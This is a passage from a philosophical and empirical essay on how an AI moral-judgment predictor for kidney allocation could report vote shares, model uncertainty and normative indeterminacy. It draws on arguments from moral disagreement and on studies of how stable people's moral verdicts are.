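| Epistemicism | There is a best choice, and we lack the information to identify it | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour | Collect more verdicts |
| Unsettled world | Values are plural, and no scheme can capture them all | Refusing a system that imposes one scheme | Don't let a model rank patients |
| Loose meaning | Terms such as "fair" mean different things to different communities | Adjusting the system until outcomes count as equitable | Agree on a definition of a fair allocation and test against it |

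(The last column is an illustration.) Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete. They want developers to look for hard choices when deciding a system's purpose, features, objective and oversight, and to give the people affected a way to object at each point. In the kidney case, patients could challenge the decision to count working hours before anyone fits a weight to it.

The first two columns are only loosely linked. A developer can learn people's preferences without believing that every moral boundary is sharp. Dobbe and colleagues also use "normative indeterminacy" to mean a lack of prior standards or consensus, which isn't the same as the lack of a fact. A case could be indeterminate in their sense simply because nobody has discussed it yet. Their advice to consult people is sound for such cases, but a flag based on their definition would indicate only the state of a debate.

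### Why a flag is different from "50%"

A 50% output can mean either that people are split or that the model is uncertain. Collecting more human verdicts would measure the split more accurately or reduce the model's uncertainty. It would not affect a flag for questions that have no determinate answer, because that flag describes the question itself.

Wang has a thought experiment that separates disagreement, uncertainty and indeterminacy. In it, every ethics expert is fully certain that no precise exchange rate between two values is the correct one. A verdict distribution would show no split, because the experts agree, and there would be no doubt to report, because they are certain. Yet they all think that the choice between the values has no best option, and a predictor couldn't report that view without a separate field for it.

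Small improvements also affect doubt and indeterminacy differently. Suppose you are unsure which patient is the better candidate, and the two have exactly the same expected value. One more month for patient A should then settle the choice, since you know that it counts in A's favour. Williams uses a version of this point, about an extra penny for one of two charities, to suggest that the difficulty of weighing unlike values isn't ordinary uncertainty. The argument works only if doubt takes the form of one exact probability. If your confidence is a range, say 30% to 70%, an extra month may not settle the choice.

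The right degree of confidence also depends on the account of indeterminacy. Derek Parfit suggested that some normative questions resemble asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald: it isn't true that he is, and it isn't true that he isn't. Williams argues that on this view you should have no confidence in either "patient A ought to get the kidney" or "patient B ought to get it", so assigning 50% to each would be wrong. On the theory he developed with Barnes, in which the world itself is unsettled, 50% may be right. A developer can't tell from the number alone whether to flag a question as indeterminate, because 50% could also reflect a tie or ignorance.

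Someone in doubt also has reason to keep investigating. Williams observes that a person who is unsure whether they made a promise can look for witnesses and hope for a particular answer. They would have nothing to look for if they already knew that there was no fact. This may be the most useful difference for readers of a predictor's output, because it tells them whether to keep gathering information.

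### An output with three fields

A developer can keep these things apart by printing them separately. In this sketch, a named panel has decided which weightings and definitions are acceptable:

| Field | Divided kidney case | Near-unanimous kidney case | Switching off the ventilator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share | Patient A 52.9%, patient B 47.1% | Patient A 99.2%, patient B 0.8% | No survey |
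| Model uncertainty | A's share is probably between 44% and 62% | A's share is probably above 90% | No basis for an estimate |
| Determinacy | Neither patient is determinately the better candidate. The order changes within the accepted weightings. | Patient A is the better candidate on every accepted weighting. | "Was it killing?" has no determinate answer, because accepted definitions disagree. "Was it wrong?": not assessed. |

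Verdict data can fill the first two fields but not the third, at least not directly. The next section discusses whether a split is any evidence of indeterminacy. The third field should default to "not assessed", since leaving it blank could suggest that an answer exists.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to the third field. When a question depends on what a word means, someone can write down the plausible definitions and check whether they all give the same verdict. When a question is one of degree, such as how long the father in the park may look away, researchers can vary the case in small steps and find the range where well-informed people see no boundary. If people who learn more about dialysis come to agree on patient A, the original split came at least partly from ignorance, which counts against the flag.

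For a weighing problem, researchers could run the small-improvement test as a survey. They would ask participants to compare A with B, with "neither is better" as an allowed answer, and then ask those who chose it to compare A+ with B. People who still say "neither" don't regard A and B as equal. The survey can't separate parity from vagueness. Wang's doubts about what respondents can distinguish also apply, though participants would only have to compare patients, not understand the theory.

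Wang also sketches a system that could apply the small-improvement test automatically. It contains many scoring models with slightly different weights and reports a preference only if they all rank the options the same way. Otherwise, it reports a hard choice. Within a certain range, a small improvement to one option wouldn't make the rankings match, so the system passes the test. Wang hasn't built it.

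This approach depends on where the weights come from. If a developer takes them from 82 participants, with one model for each, a conflict between the models only reflects disagreement between participants, and the third field repeats the first. The models must represent weightings that are each acceptable, and someone has to argue that they are. Wang warns that a small group of experts would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy. One compromise is to let patients, surgeons and members of the public debate the limits of the range of acceptable weightings, and to publish that range beside the flag.

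### Objections to the flag

The most basic objection is that to flag a question as having no determinate answer is to make a contestable philosophical claim. Epistemicists think this claim is never true. A utilitarian who counts only years of life gained thinks that patient B is the right choice and that the flag hides this. Nothing in a model's training on verdicts qualifies it to decide between these views.

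A plain verdict is contestable too, since "patient A should get the kidney" implies that there is an answer and that A is it. But this shows only that the flag is no worse than a plain verdict, not that the flag is true. The last part of the objection seems correct, and the best response is to have people, rather than the model, settle the determinacy field for a type of case. They should give their reasons and word the entry conditionally: "If a dependent may count for anything from 3 to 12 years of life, neither patient is determinately the better candidate." The utilitarian can accept that sentence even while rejecting the range.

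Another objection is that the border between determinate and indeterminate questions is itself unclear. For the father in the park, there is no obvious second at which looking away stops being clearly fine and becomes borderline. The limits on the weights have the same problem. Suppose the panel allows a dependent to count for at most 5 years of life and a year of waiting for at most 2.4. Patient A's total is then at most 9.8, and patient B comes first on every weighting. If the second limit is 2.6 instead, patient A's total can reach 10.2 and the flag appears, yet nobody could justify choosing 2.4 over 2.6.

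The flag can still be useful, because a blurred border can have clear cases on both sides. No sensible change to the limits would put the near-unanimous case in doubt. Near the border, the developer can report how fragile the result is, for example "this flag disappears if a year of waiting counts for less than 2.5 years of life". That is more informative than a second flag for cases where it is unclear whether the first applies, and the second flag would have an unclear border too.

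The practical worry is that a company could avoid offending anyone by declaring every awkward question indeterminate. In the earlier example of landlords who refuse to rent to Roma families, carelessly giving that answer would imply that there is no fact about whether the families were wronged, while abstaining would leave that open.

A developer can make evasion harder by requiring every flag to name the word or weighing that leaves the question unsettled, and to give at least two acceptable ways of settling it that lead to different verdicts. In the rental case, the developer would have to defend as acceptable a weighting on which the landlord's prejudice outweighs a family's need for a home. Outsiders could then challenge that claim, which they can't do with a bare "no determinate answer".

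When the predictor flags a question as having no determinate answer, it should also report whatever is still determinate. In the divided kidney case, a patient identical to A except for gaining only five years is a worse candidate than A on every acceptable weighting, so a hospital that passed over A for that patient would have chosen wrongly.

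## Does divided judgment show that there is no moral fact?

A developer who has the vote shares for the divided kidney case still has to fill in the determinacy field. The split, with 52.9% of answers favoring patient A and 47.1% favoring patient B, might seem to show that there is no correct answer. Philosophers have long argued over a broader version of this inference. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, and their critics often cite moral disagreement as evidence against this.

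The critics conclude that there are no moral facts at all. A developer needs only the narrower conclusion that there is no moral fact about the case on which judgment is split. A realist can accept this, because realism requires only that some moral questions have objective answers.

### Ten arguments with one name

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, works through ten different arguments from disagreement. One that he hears often in the classroom is very short:

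1. The ancient Greeks believed that slavery is permissible.
2. We believe that it is not.
3. Therefore, there is no objective truth about whether slavery is permissible.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the Greeks may have been wrong. Inferring from a 52.9% to 47.1% split that there is no moral fact is the same mistake.

The philosopher John Mackie gave a better argument in 1977. On a common reading, he reasons from an observation to whatever explains it best:

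1. Moral views differ deeply between societies, between periods and between groups within a society.
2. The best explanation is that moral views reflect people's ways of life, and not more or less accurate perceptions of objective values.
3. Therefore, moral views do not reflect objective values.

In Mackie's example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Enoch points out that Mackie's conclusion is only about our opinions. There could still be moral facts that our opinions fail to track, although a realist would find little comfort in facts that nobody can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) adds that Mackie's explanation is neutral, since living monogamously could shape people's opinions of monogamy whether or not there is a moral fact about it. So the explanation may remove a reason to believe in moral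 facts, but it doesn't show that there are none.

To get further, a critic needs a premise about what we should expect to see if there were a moral fact. David Wiggins suggested that if something is true, people will come to agree on it in favorable circumstances. Applied to a single question, this gives a valid argument:

1. If there were a fact about the question, people would come to agree on it in favorable circumstances.
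2. People would go on disagreeing about the question even in favorable circumstances.
3. Therefore, there is no fact about the question.

This argument reaches the narrow conclusion that a developer wants, but its second premise is hard to establish. A website survey isn't the best setting for moral thought. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied a disagreement that might survive in more favorable circumstances. They asked why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that allows harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers of the South came from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliating protected a man's cattle. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues tentatively argue that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this difference, but careful reflection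 might still end the disagreement. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as favorable circumstances, for example whether emotion distorts moral judgment or informs it.

Enoch has a more general reason for doubting that anybody could establish the second premise. Joan and John, both intelligent, sober and careful, do the same long calculation and get different results. Because we already believe that sums have answers, we conclude that at least one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, rather than that the sum has no answer. Someone who already believes in moral facts can draw the same conclusion when two sensible people disagree about whether the state should ban a drug.

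The comparison is slightly too favorable to realism, since Joan and John can usually find the mistake by checking each other's work. Enoch concedes that for someone with no prior view on realism, a disagreement in which neither side seems at fault is some evidence against it. But that evidence can't be conclusive, because philosophers also disagree, persistently and without obvious blunders, about whether arguments from disagreement work. If that kind of disagreement always meant that there was no fact, there would be no fact about whether those arguments are sound.

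### Other explanations of a split

A split is better evidence for the absence of a fact if other explanations do badly. Each of the main candidates would lead us to expect something different:

| Explanation | How it could apply to the kidney case | What we should expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different beliefs about non-moral facts | Some people assume that a relative would take over the care of patient A's dependent, and others assume that nobody would | Verdicts move closer together once everybody has the same information |
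| Self-interest or bias | People who look after an elderly parent favor patient A | Verdicts follow what people stand to gain or lose |
| Faulty reasoning | Someone weighs the years of life gained and forgets the waiting time | The split shrinks when people check their reasoning |
| Different meanings or standards | By "should get the kidney", some people mean "would benefit most" and others mean "has the strongest claim" | People accept each other's verdicts once they have stated their standards |
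| Indeterminacy | No fact fixes how many years of life a dependent is worth | Well-informed people lose confidence in both verdicts |
| No moral facts at all | Verdicts only reflect how people live | Ways of life explain people's verdicts on every moral question, including those on which they agree |

Enoch thinks that self-interest explains a great deal of moral disagreement. It would have been surprising if the slaveholding South had thought slavery wrong and the North had not. Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, self-interest can explain why nearly everybody else disagrees, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people. Self-interest could also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake.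 It probably explains less of the kidney split, since the patients were fictional and no participant stood to gain a kidney.

Several of these explanations could be true of the same survey. All of them are compatible with a split of 52.9% to 47.1%, so we can't determine from the percentages which are right.

### Can both sides be right?

Relativists think the truth of a moral claim depends on somebody's standards. In the crudest version, a moral claim reports the speaker's attitude. If Jane says eating meat is wrong and Eric says it isn't, Jane reports that she disapproves of it and Eric reports that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, but then Jane and Eric aren't disagreeing, and they certainly seem to be. G. E. Moore made this objection in 1912.

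Some relativists answer that Jane and Eric disagree in attitude, as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut. Others argue that disagreement can be faultless, meaning that one person affirms a claim, another denies it, and neither is mistaken. On one such view, the truth of "eating meat is wrong" varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Each assessor must say that at most one of Jane and Eric is right, but assessors with different standards may disagree about which one.

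If this account of the kidney case is correct, "there is no determinate answer" would be the wrong output. The answer is patient B for assessors who put years of life first, and patient A for those who give priority to dependents and waiting time. A predictor should then name the standard with the verdict, much as a steerable model does when a user chooses a viewpoint.

People from very different communities may mean different things by their moral words. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, asks whether the ancient Egyptians and the Aztecs would really have disagreed about whether it is "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice. According to one influential theory of meaning, the right interpretation of people is, within limits, the one that makes most of their beliefs true. If a community applies its word for "wrong" to very different actions than we do,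 the theory may imply that the word expresses a different concept, so its members don't contradict us. Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street use a similar principle to argue for relativism. Dogramaci thinks the principle doesn't threaten realism, because it is still simply wrong to torture a pig for fun, whatever concept other people have.

If distant populations mean different things by "should", pooling their verdicts could combine answers to different questions, which is a reason for caution. But a difference in meaning is a weak explanation of the kidney split, because all 82 participants came through the same website and most of them presumably meant much the same by "should". Dogramaci also finds it intuitive that colleagues who argue about morality really disagree.

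### Pockets of indeterminacy

Realists can also concede part of the critics' case by holding that morality is objective but indeterminate on some questions, a reply Russ Shafer-Landau developed in the 1990s. On this view, even ideal judges would not converge on those questions, because they have no single correct verdict. Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion, and thought people might often stop disagreeing if they gave up the assumption that every act is either wrong or not wrong.

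The reply would suit a developer well, since it lets the predictor flag the divided kidney case and give a plain verdict on the near-unanimous one. But it has several difficulties.

Enoch objects that appealing to indeterminacy makes the realist's problem worse. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, then people who are sure that it is and people who are sure that it isn't are both mistaken, so the realist has to explain two errors instead of one. This is a good point about campaigners, but it applies less well to survey answers. Participants who had to pick a patient and picked A made no mistake unless they also believed that A was determinately the better candidate.

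A related difficulty is that competent judges should notice when a question is indeterminate and stop arguing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that competent people don't argue hardest over the moral questions most likely to be vague. Few people feel strongly about whether a father may look away from his child for 30 seconds or for 31.

Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, answers by distinguishing disagreement from a failure to converge. Suppose two people face the same hard choice and decide differently, but each thinks the other's decision was reasonable too. They have failed to converge, but neither has made an error. If each instead insists that the other's choice was unreasonable, they disagree, and if the question is indeterminate, both are wrong. Vasile holds that ideal judges of an indeterminate question would all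 recognize that no single verdict is correct, even if they then chose differently.

This answer is convincing, and it implies that a survey recording only "patient A" or "patient B" can't distinguish the tolerant pair from the intolerant one. Asking participants whether it would be unreasonable to choose the other patient would separate them.

Realists also can't explain every moral disagreement by saying that the disputed question is indeterminate. If most serious moral controversies were indeterminate, few moral facts would be left, and Enoch says this would be no victory for the realist. Vasile concludes that realists should also point to how much people agree on, and then show that this agreement comes from a reliable way of forming moral beliefs and not just from a shared upbringing. Vasile thinks realists can do this, but it is a second large task.

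Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, argues that one kind of realist can't use the reply at all. The target is non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are objective and can't be reduced to natural ones such as causing pain. Abe, a psychotherapist, has promised his family a weekend without work when a distraught patient phones. It is clearly permissible for him to spend one hour with the patient and clearly impermissible to spend eight, and somewhere in between it is unclear. The non-naturalist has to say whether the property of being permissible is itself vague or has an exact boundary:

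- If it is vague, Constantinescu argues, its borderline region depends on how speakers use the word, or else the property breaks down into a range of more precise ones. The first option threatens its objectivity and the second invites the reduction that non-naturalists reject.
- If it has an exact boundary, then perhaps Abe acts permissibly by staying for exactly four hours and wrongly by staying a nanosecond longer. He could never know this, and it seems absurd to praise him in one case and blame him in the other.

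A non-naturalist could reply that an act that only just counts as wrong deserves barely any blame, so the nanosecond makes only a tiny moral difference. Even if the dilemma succeeds, it doesn't show that moral questions are always determinate. Constantinescu believes moral terms are vague and thinks other theories, including naturalist forms of realism, can accommodate this vagueness. A developer can flag a borderline case without settling this dispute.

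### "No right answer" needs its own defense

Suppose you have thought hard about the two kidney patients and can't say who should get the kidney. Dworkin (1996), in *Objectivity and Truth*, argues that you may conclude only that you are uncertain, not that there is no right answer.

He argues that uncertainty is the default and that indeterminacy has to be argued for. If you find the reasons on both sides equally persuasive, you can declare yourself uncertain without further argument, but you can't conclude that there is no answer, because there may be one you haven't found. "A should get it", "B should get it" and "there is no right answer" are rival claims, and anyone who makes one of them owes a reason for it. The same applies to an observer who sees other people disagree. If one person says that abortion is wicked, another says that it isn't and a third says that the matter is indeterminate,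 the observer needs as much argument to side with the third person as with either of the others.

Dworkin holds that the reason for claiming a moral question has no right answer must also be a moral one. Under utilitarianism, for example, Antigone's right choice about burying her brother was whichever would produce the most happiness overall, even if nobody can work out which that was. To claim that there was no right answer, you have to reject that moral theory.

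He gives an example of such a claim that he is willing to defend. He thinks that Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but that Picasso and Beethoven can't be ranked and aren't exactly equal either, because we can measure an artist's achievement only as a response to a particular tradition, so comparisons across traditions have to be rough. He admits that he may change his mind, but his argument is about art and doesn't rely on disagreement among critics.

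Confusing uncertainty with the absence of an answer can do harm. Dworkin cites the Catholic Church's argument that people who are uncertain whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because it would be terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. The argument has no force for someone convinced that the question has no answer. A predictor that printed "no determinate answer" when it should have printed "uncertain" would therefore remove a reason to be careful.

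A split does give people reason to be uncertain. Sarah McGrath, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. On this principle, a participant who learns how evenly the answers divided probably doesn't know that patient A should get the kidney. That leaves open whether there is a fact about who should get it.

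The best answer to Dworkin is to accept the burden of proof and meet it. Constantinescu does this with evidence that doesn't depend on disagreement. Honesty comes in degrees, but nobody can say exactly how much more honest one person is than another. The small-step reasoning about drops of blood also applies to honesty, because no single small lie seems to turn an honest person into a dishonest one. "Honest" is like "bald" in both respects. Dworkin could reply that this shows something about a word and not about morality. But Constantinescu also reports a moral argument by Matthew Kramer, which is the kind of reason Dworkin asks for. Kramer argues that exact and unknowable boundaries would be unfair, because people would do wrong by crossing lines that nobody could see.

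Kramer's argument works best for questions of degree, such as how long Abe may stay. It is less persuasive for the kidney case, because it isn't absurd to think that one extra day of life could tip the balance. The argument for indeterminacy there rests on the judgment that an extra month for patient A would not settle the choice. That is also a moral judgment, and some people reject it. Still, Dworkin allows a claim of indeterminacy to rest on a conviction that the speaker can't fully argue for, as long as rival claims get the same allowance.

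He also warns that having to act can change the question. If Congress ordered a statue of whichever was the greater artist, Picasso or Beethoven, officials could not answer "neither". They would have to choose, perhaps by considering which statue would do more for public appreciation of the arts, and that question might have a right answer. Similarly, "Which patient is the better candidate?" may have no determinate answer even if "What should the hospital do now?" has one.

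### Agreement and fact can come apart

All four combinations of agreement and fact are possible:

| | There is a fact about which answer is correct | There is no such fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People agree | Everybody says that it is wrong to torture a pig for fun | Every judge says that neither of two options is better |
| People divide | Joan and John get different results for the same sum | Two people argue over whether a man with thinning hair is bald |

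The pig example assumes that there are moral facts. Someone who denies this can substitute a sum on which everybody gets the same result.

The judges in the top right cell resemble the unanimous experts in Wang's thought experiment, who all think that no option is best. If a survey made them pick one, they might split 53 to 47, and the case would move to the bottom right cell even though nobody had changed their mind. If they all picked the same option, perhaps because it came first on the screen, the case would look like the pig example.

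### How far a split should change the estimate

A split can still be evidence of indeterminacy if splits are more common on indeterminate questions than on determinate ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 moral questions have no determinate answer, and that people divide closely on 80% of them. Suppose people also divide closely on 30% of the other 900, because of ignorance, bias and other causes. The closely divided questions then include 80 indeterminate and 270 determinate ones, so the chance that one of them is indeterminate is 80 out of 350, or 23%. That is higher than the original 10%, but a closely divided question still probably has a determinate answer. Even if people divided closely on every indeterminate question, the chance would rise only to 27%.

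The result changes a lot with what else we observe:

| What we observe | How often on indeterminate questions | How often on determinate questions | Chance that the question is indeterminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People divide closely | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| Well-informed people divide closely, and each side is sure that the other is wrong | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Most well-informed people say that neither option is better | 60% | 10% | 40% |

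The middle row follows the objection that competent judges would notice when a moral question has no determinate answer and would stop insisting on one. If that is right, a bitter dispute between experts is evidence against indeterminacy, and experts all declining to take a side would be much better evidence for it than a split.

The starting figure of 10% can't come from the votes either. Someone who is certain that only years of life count would start at zero for the kidney case, and no split in the votes would change their mind. Enoch makes the same point about realism in general, arguing that how good an explanation of disagreement is depends partly on what we already had reason to believe.

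The 52.9% figure in the divided kidney case should therefore raise the probability of indeterminacy only modestly. Surveys could provide some of the missing evidence, such as whether people still disagree when they have the same information about patient A's dependent, and whether they think choosing the other patient would be unreasonable. But surveys can't show that no exact exchange rate between years of life and dependents is correct. That claim needs a separate argument, which would be just as strong or weak if the vote had been 90 to 10.

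## Can verdict data separate disagreement, changing minds and indecision?

The 52.9% to 47.1% split in the divided kidney case could come from people who firmly disagree, people who all waver, or people who favor neither patient and pick one only because the survey requires a choice.

| | Firm disagreement | Everybody wavers | Everybody is undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round of answers | 53 to 47 | 53 to 47 | 53 to 47 |
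| How often people give their own more common answer over 20 rounds | 100% | About 59% | Between about 59% and 100%, depending on how they pick |
| Answers when the survey offers a coin flip | Few coin flips | Hard to predict | Mostly coin flips |

Most surveys stop after one round, so a developer who trains on them can't tell which group gave the answers. This affects what the predictor should output, because "47% of people favor patient B" is true only of the firm group. Nobody in the other two groups has a settled preference for B.

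### Asking the same person twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, which included the divided kidney case. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. To stop people from recognizing these pairs, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reshuffled the order of the features.

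Many people dropped out, and the analysis covers only the 19 in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. The 52.9% therefore comes from 52 of the 82 people recruited, and its margin of error is closer to 11 points either way than to 8 or 9.

In the paper, stability is the share of a person's answers to a case that match that person's more common answer, so it can't fall below 50%. Average stability was about 99% on cases where nearly everybody agreed. On the divided cases, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time according to the abstract, but the averages for the four most divided cases range only from 10.3% to 14.2%.

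For the case with the 52.9% split, average stability was 86.4%. If people had answered at random each time, it would have been about 59%, because 20 random answers rarely divide exactly ten and ten, so one answer is usually more common. For someone who skipped half the sessions and saw the case only ten times, it would have been about 62%. The observed figure is far higher, so pure wavering can't explain the split.

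The spread across people is more informative than the average:

| Stability on the divided case | Number of people |
| --- | --- |
| 50% to 59% | 4 |
| 60% to 69% | 4 |
| 70% to 79% | 7 |
| 80% to 89% | 10 |
| 90% to 99% | 15 |
| 100% | 15 |

The counts add up to 55, but the analysis included 52 people, with no explanation in the paper for the difference. More than half of these people gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Someone picking at random 20 times would do that about once in 2,500 tries. Perhaps eight people were close to guessing.

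We can also estimate how much of the split is disagreement. Answers to the divided case from two different people differ about 50% of the time. Two answers from the same person would never differ if the split were pure disagreement, and would differ 50% of the time if it were pure instability. The published average and spread of stability imply that they differ about 20% of the time. By this measure, roughly three fifths of the split is disagreement between people and two fifths is instability within them.

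Unstable answers also make a group look more evenly divided than it is. Suppose everybody picks their preferred patient 86.4% of the time. For patient A to get 52.9% of the answers, about 54% of people must prefer A, because wavering moves more answers from A to B than from B to A. The difference is small here but grows with the size of the majority. If 80% of people preferred A and wavered as much, A would get only about 72% of the answers.

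These estimates assume that each person has a fixed chance of picking A and judged each case afresh. Anyone who recognized a repeated case and copied their earlier answer to appear consistent would make the group look more stable than it is.

### Unstable answers are not careless answers

Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they weren't paying attention, a problem researchers could address by discarding hasty responses. On the divided case, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

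The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since the near-unanimous case has as many as the divided one. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and used it to score both patients. They found that people were less stable when their own two scores were close, meaning that the choice was close for them.

When a person gives different answers to the same choice between patients, there could be two explanations. The person may find the choice hard and reach different answers while trying to get it right each time. Or the person may be indifferent between the patients, in which case picking A on Monday and B on Thursday is a consistent way to treat a tie. Boerstler and colleagues raise this second possibility and add that the patients won't be indifferent, so a developer still needs to know when a participant is.

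They also trained a separate model on each session of each participant and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched 79.6% of the time for two models of the same person and 73.4% of the time for models of two different people. This small difference makes people look less consistent than they are, because the same-person models were each trained on only one session, while the different-person models were trained on all of a person's sessions. With far less data, the same-person models had more random error. Even an artificial participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly scored only 88.6% on the same-person test. The gap between 79.6% and 88.6% is better evidence that people's way of deciding shifted a little between sessions.

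### Reflection or noise?

Ideally, a predictor would follow a change of verdict that came from reflection and ignore one that came from tiredness. The 404-person study by Keswani and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell the two apart, even when people answer the same questions in several sessions over as long as two weeks. The study described kidney patients by eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session repeated six pairs of patients twice, and the pairs differed in how many trade-offs they involved. People changed their answers least on the two pairs where seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other, and more on the pairs where several features favored each patient.

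The researchers then split people by whether their answers to repeated pairs were stable and by whether a model of their choices stayed the same from session to session. The two largest groups were the people stable in both ways (147) and those unstable in both ways (153).

People in the stable group tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues give two possible explanations. The participants may have got tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they think by making choices, in which case the developer should prefer the later answers. The record of choices is the same either way, so a developer can't tell from it which answers to train on. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone.

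The instability also made people harder to predict. On average, models trained on one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) trained on everyone's answers together, though that model made more errors on every group.

Part of this extra error is unavoidable. If somebody gives their usual answer 86.4% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual answer will still be wrong 13.6% of the time, and a better model can't fix that. A high error rate on such a person therefore doesn't show that the model has their usual answer wrong.

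How a model's error changes over time is more informative. If people flip at random, the error should stay constant, but if their views change lastingly, it should grow as the training data gets older. For the doubly unstable group, the error of models trained on the first, third or fourth session rose as participants went on answering, while the trend for models trained on the second session was borderline. So at least some of these people's answers drifted rather than just varying at random, though the drift could come from fatigue as well as reflection.

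Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested more directly whether people change their verdicts for reasons. They used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants, most of them British, rated whether the person should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The figure was 8% for the surgeon and 20% for a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by three and a half points on average, so these weren't just small shifts around the middle of the scale.

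The researchers then brought 241 participants back for a third round and looked for three signs of reasoned change:

- **Lasting changes.** Someone who has found a good reason should stick with the new verdict. But people who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again.
- **Reflective people.** Participants who like to think things over should change more often. Scores on three tests of reflectiveness predicted changes weakly or not at all.
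- **People's own accounts.** About 16% said that they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that their data don't support the idea that most changes come from reasons. The first sign is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 12% of ratings switched sides between the second and third rounds, so even with five times the odds, about a third of the earlier switchers switched back. The other two thirds may have kept their new verdict, at least for a week. As the researchers admit, people are also poor at knowing why they judged as they did, so the third sign counts against reasoned change only to the extent that people notice and remember such changes.

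### Offering people a coin

Repeating the question identifies people who waver, but it misses undecided people who have a habitual way of breaking ties. Someone who can't choose between the kidney patients and always falls back on waiting time will pick patient A all 20 times, just like someone with a firm conviction. Adding a third answer option might identify these undecided people.

In the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, one group had to choose a patient and the other could flip a coin, which it did in 275 of its 930 answers. A natural assumption is that undecided people have no preference, so that a forced choice just scatters their answers evenly. If so, a researcher could recover the result of the forced survey by dropping the coin flips or by counting each flip as half a vote for each patient:

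| Way of counting | Calculation | Share for the more popular patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People had to choose | 751 / 900 | 83.4% |
| Coin offered, flips dropped | 581 / 655 | 88.7% |
| Coin offered, flips halved | 718.5 / 930 | 77.3% |

Neither dropping the coin flips nor splitting them evenly gives the forced survey's 83.4%, and McElfresh and colleagues found both gaps too large to attribute to chance. Dropping the flips overstates the majority because it removes people who would have chosen the more popular patient less often than everyone else did. Splitting them evenly understates it because these people would still have chosen that patient more than half the time. About 71% of the 275 coin flips would have to become votes for the more popular patient to match the forced survey.

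Many people who flip a coin therefore have a preference that they would rather not act on. This matters most when the split is close. McElfresh and colleagues give an invented example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when people must choose, but Y leads by 5 to 4 when voters can say they are undecided and seven do. The same could happen in the divided kidney case. If 30 of every 100 answers went to the coin, and 71% of those had been reluctant votes for patient A, then patient B would lead by about 38 to 32. There's no evidence that reluctant votes would lean so strongly towards A in such an even case, but a modest excess of them on A's side would be enough to erase a six-point lead.

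The results for single questions show how little a split says about indecision:

| Question | Votes when people had to choose | Votes when they could flip a coin | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 42 to 18 | 40 to 13 | 9 |
| 11 | 43 to 17 | 41 to 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 54 to 6 | 22 to 5 | 35 |
| 13 | 55 to 5 | 29 to 4 | 29 |

People disagreed on questions 4 and 11 and were willing to say so, as few wanted the coin. On questions 10 and 13, nearly everyone gave the same answer when forced to choose, but about half of the people given a coin used it. A predictor trained on the forced answers would report strong agreement on question 10 and would not show that many people preferred not to decide.

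Each group had only around 60 people, so individual rows could easily be off by several votes. An error of that size can't explain the difference between 9 flips and 35.

### Three reasons for flipping

McElfresh and colleagues turned three explanations of indecision from philosophy, psychology and economics into mathematical models. In each model, a person gives each patient a score u, the weighted sum of the patient's features, and has a threshold λ (lambda) for preferring to flip a coin.

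In the *difference* model, a person flips when the two patients' scores are nearly the same. The probability of a flip is

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. With λ = 1, someone who scores the patients equally flips 58% of the time. If the scores differ by 2, the probability falls to 27%, and if they differ by 4, to 5%.

In the *desirability* model, whether a person flips a coin depends on how strong the patients' claims are, not on how much they differ. A person may flip because both patients have such a strong claim that turning either away seems terrible, or because neither has much of a claim. In the *conflict* model, a person flips unless one patient is better on every feature.

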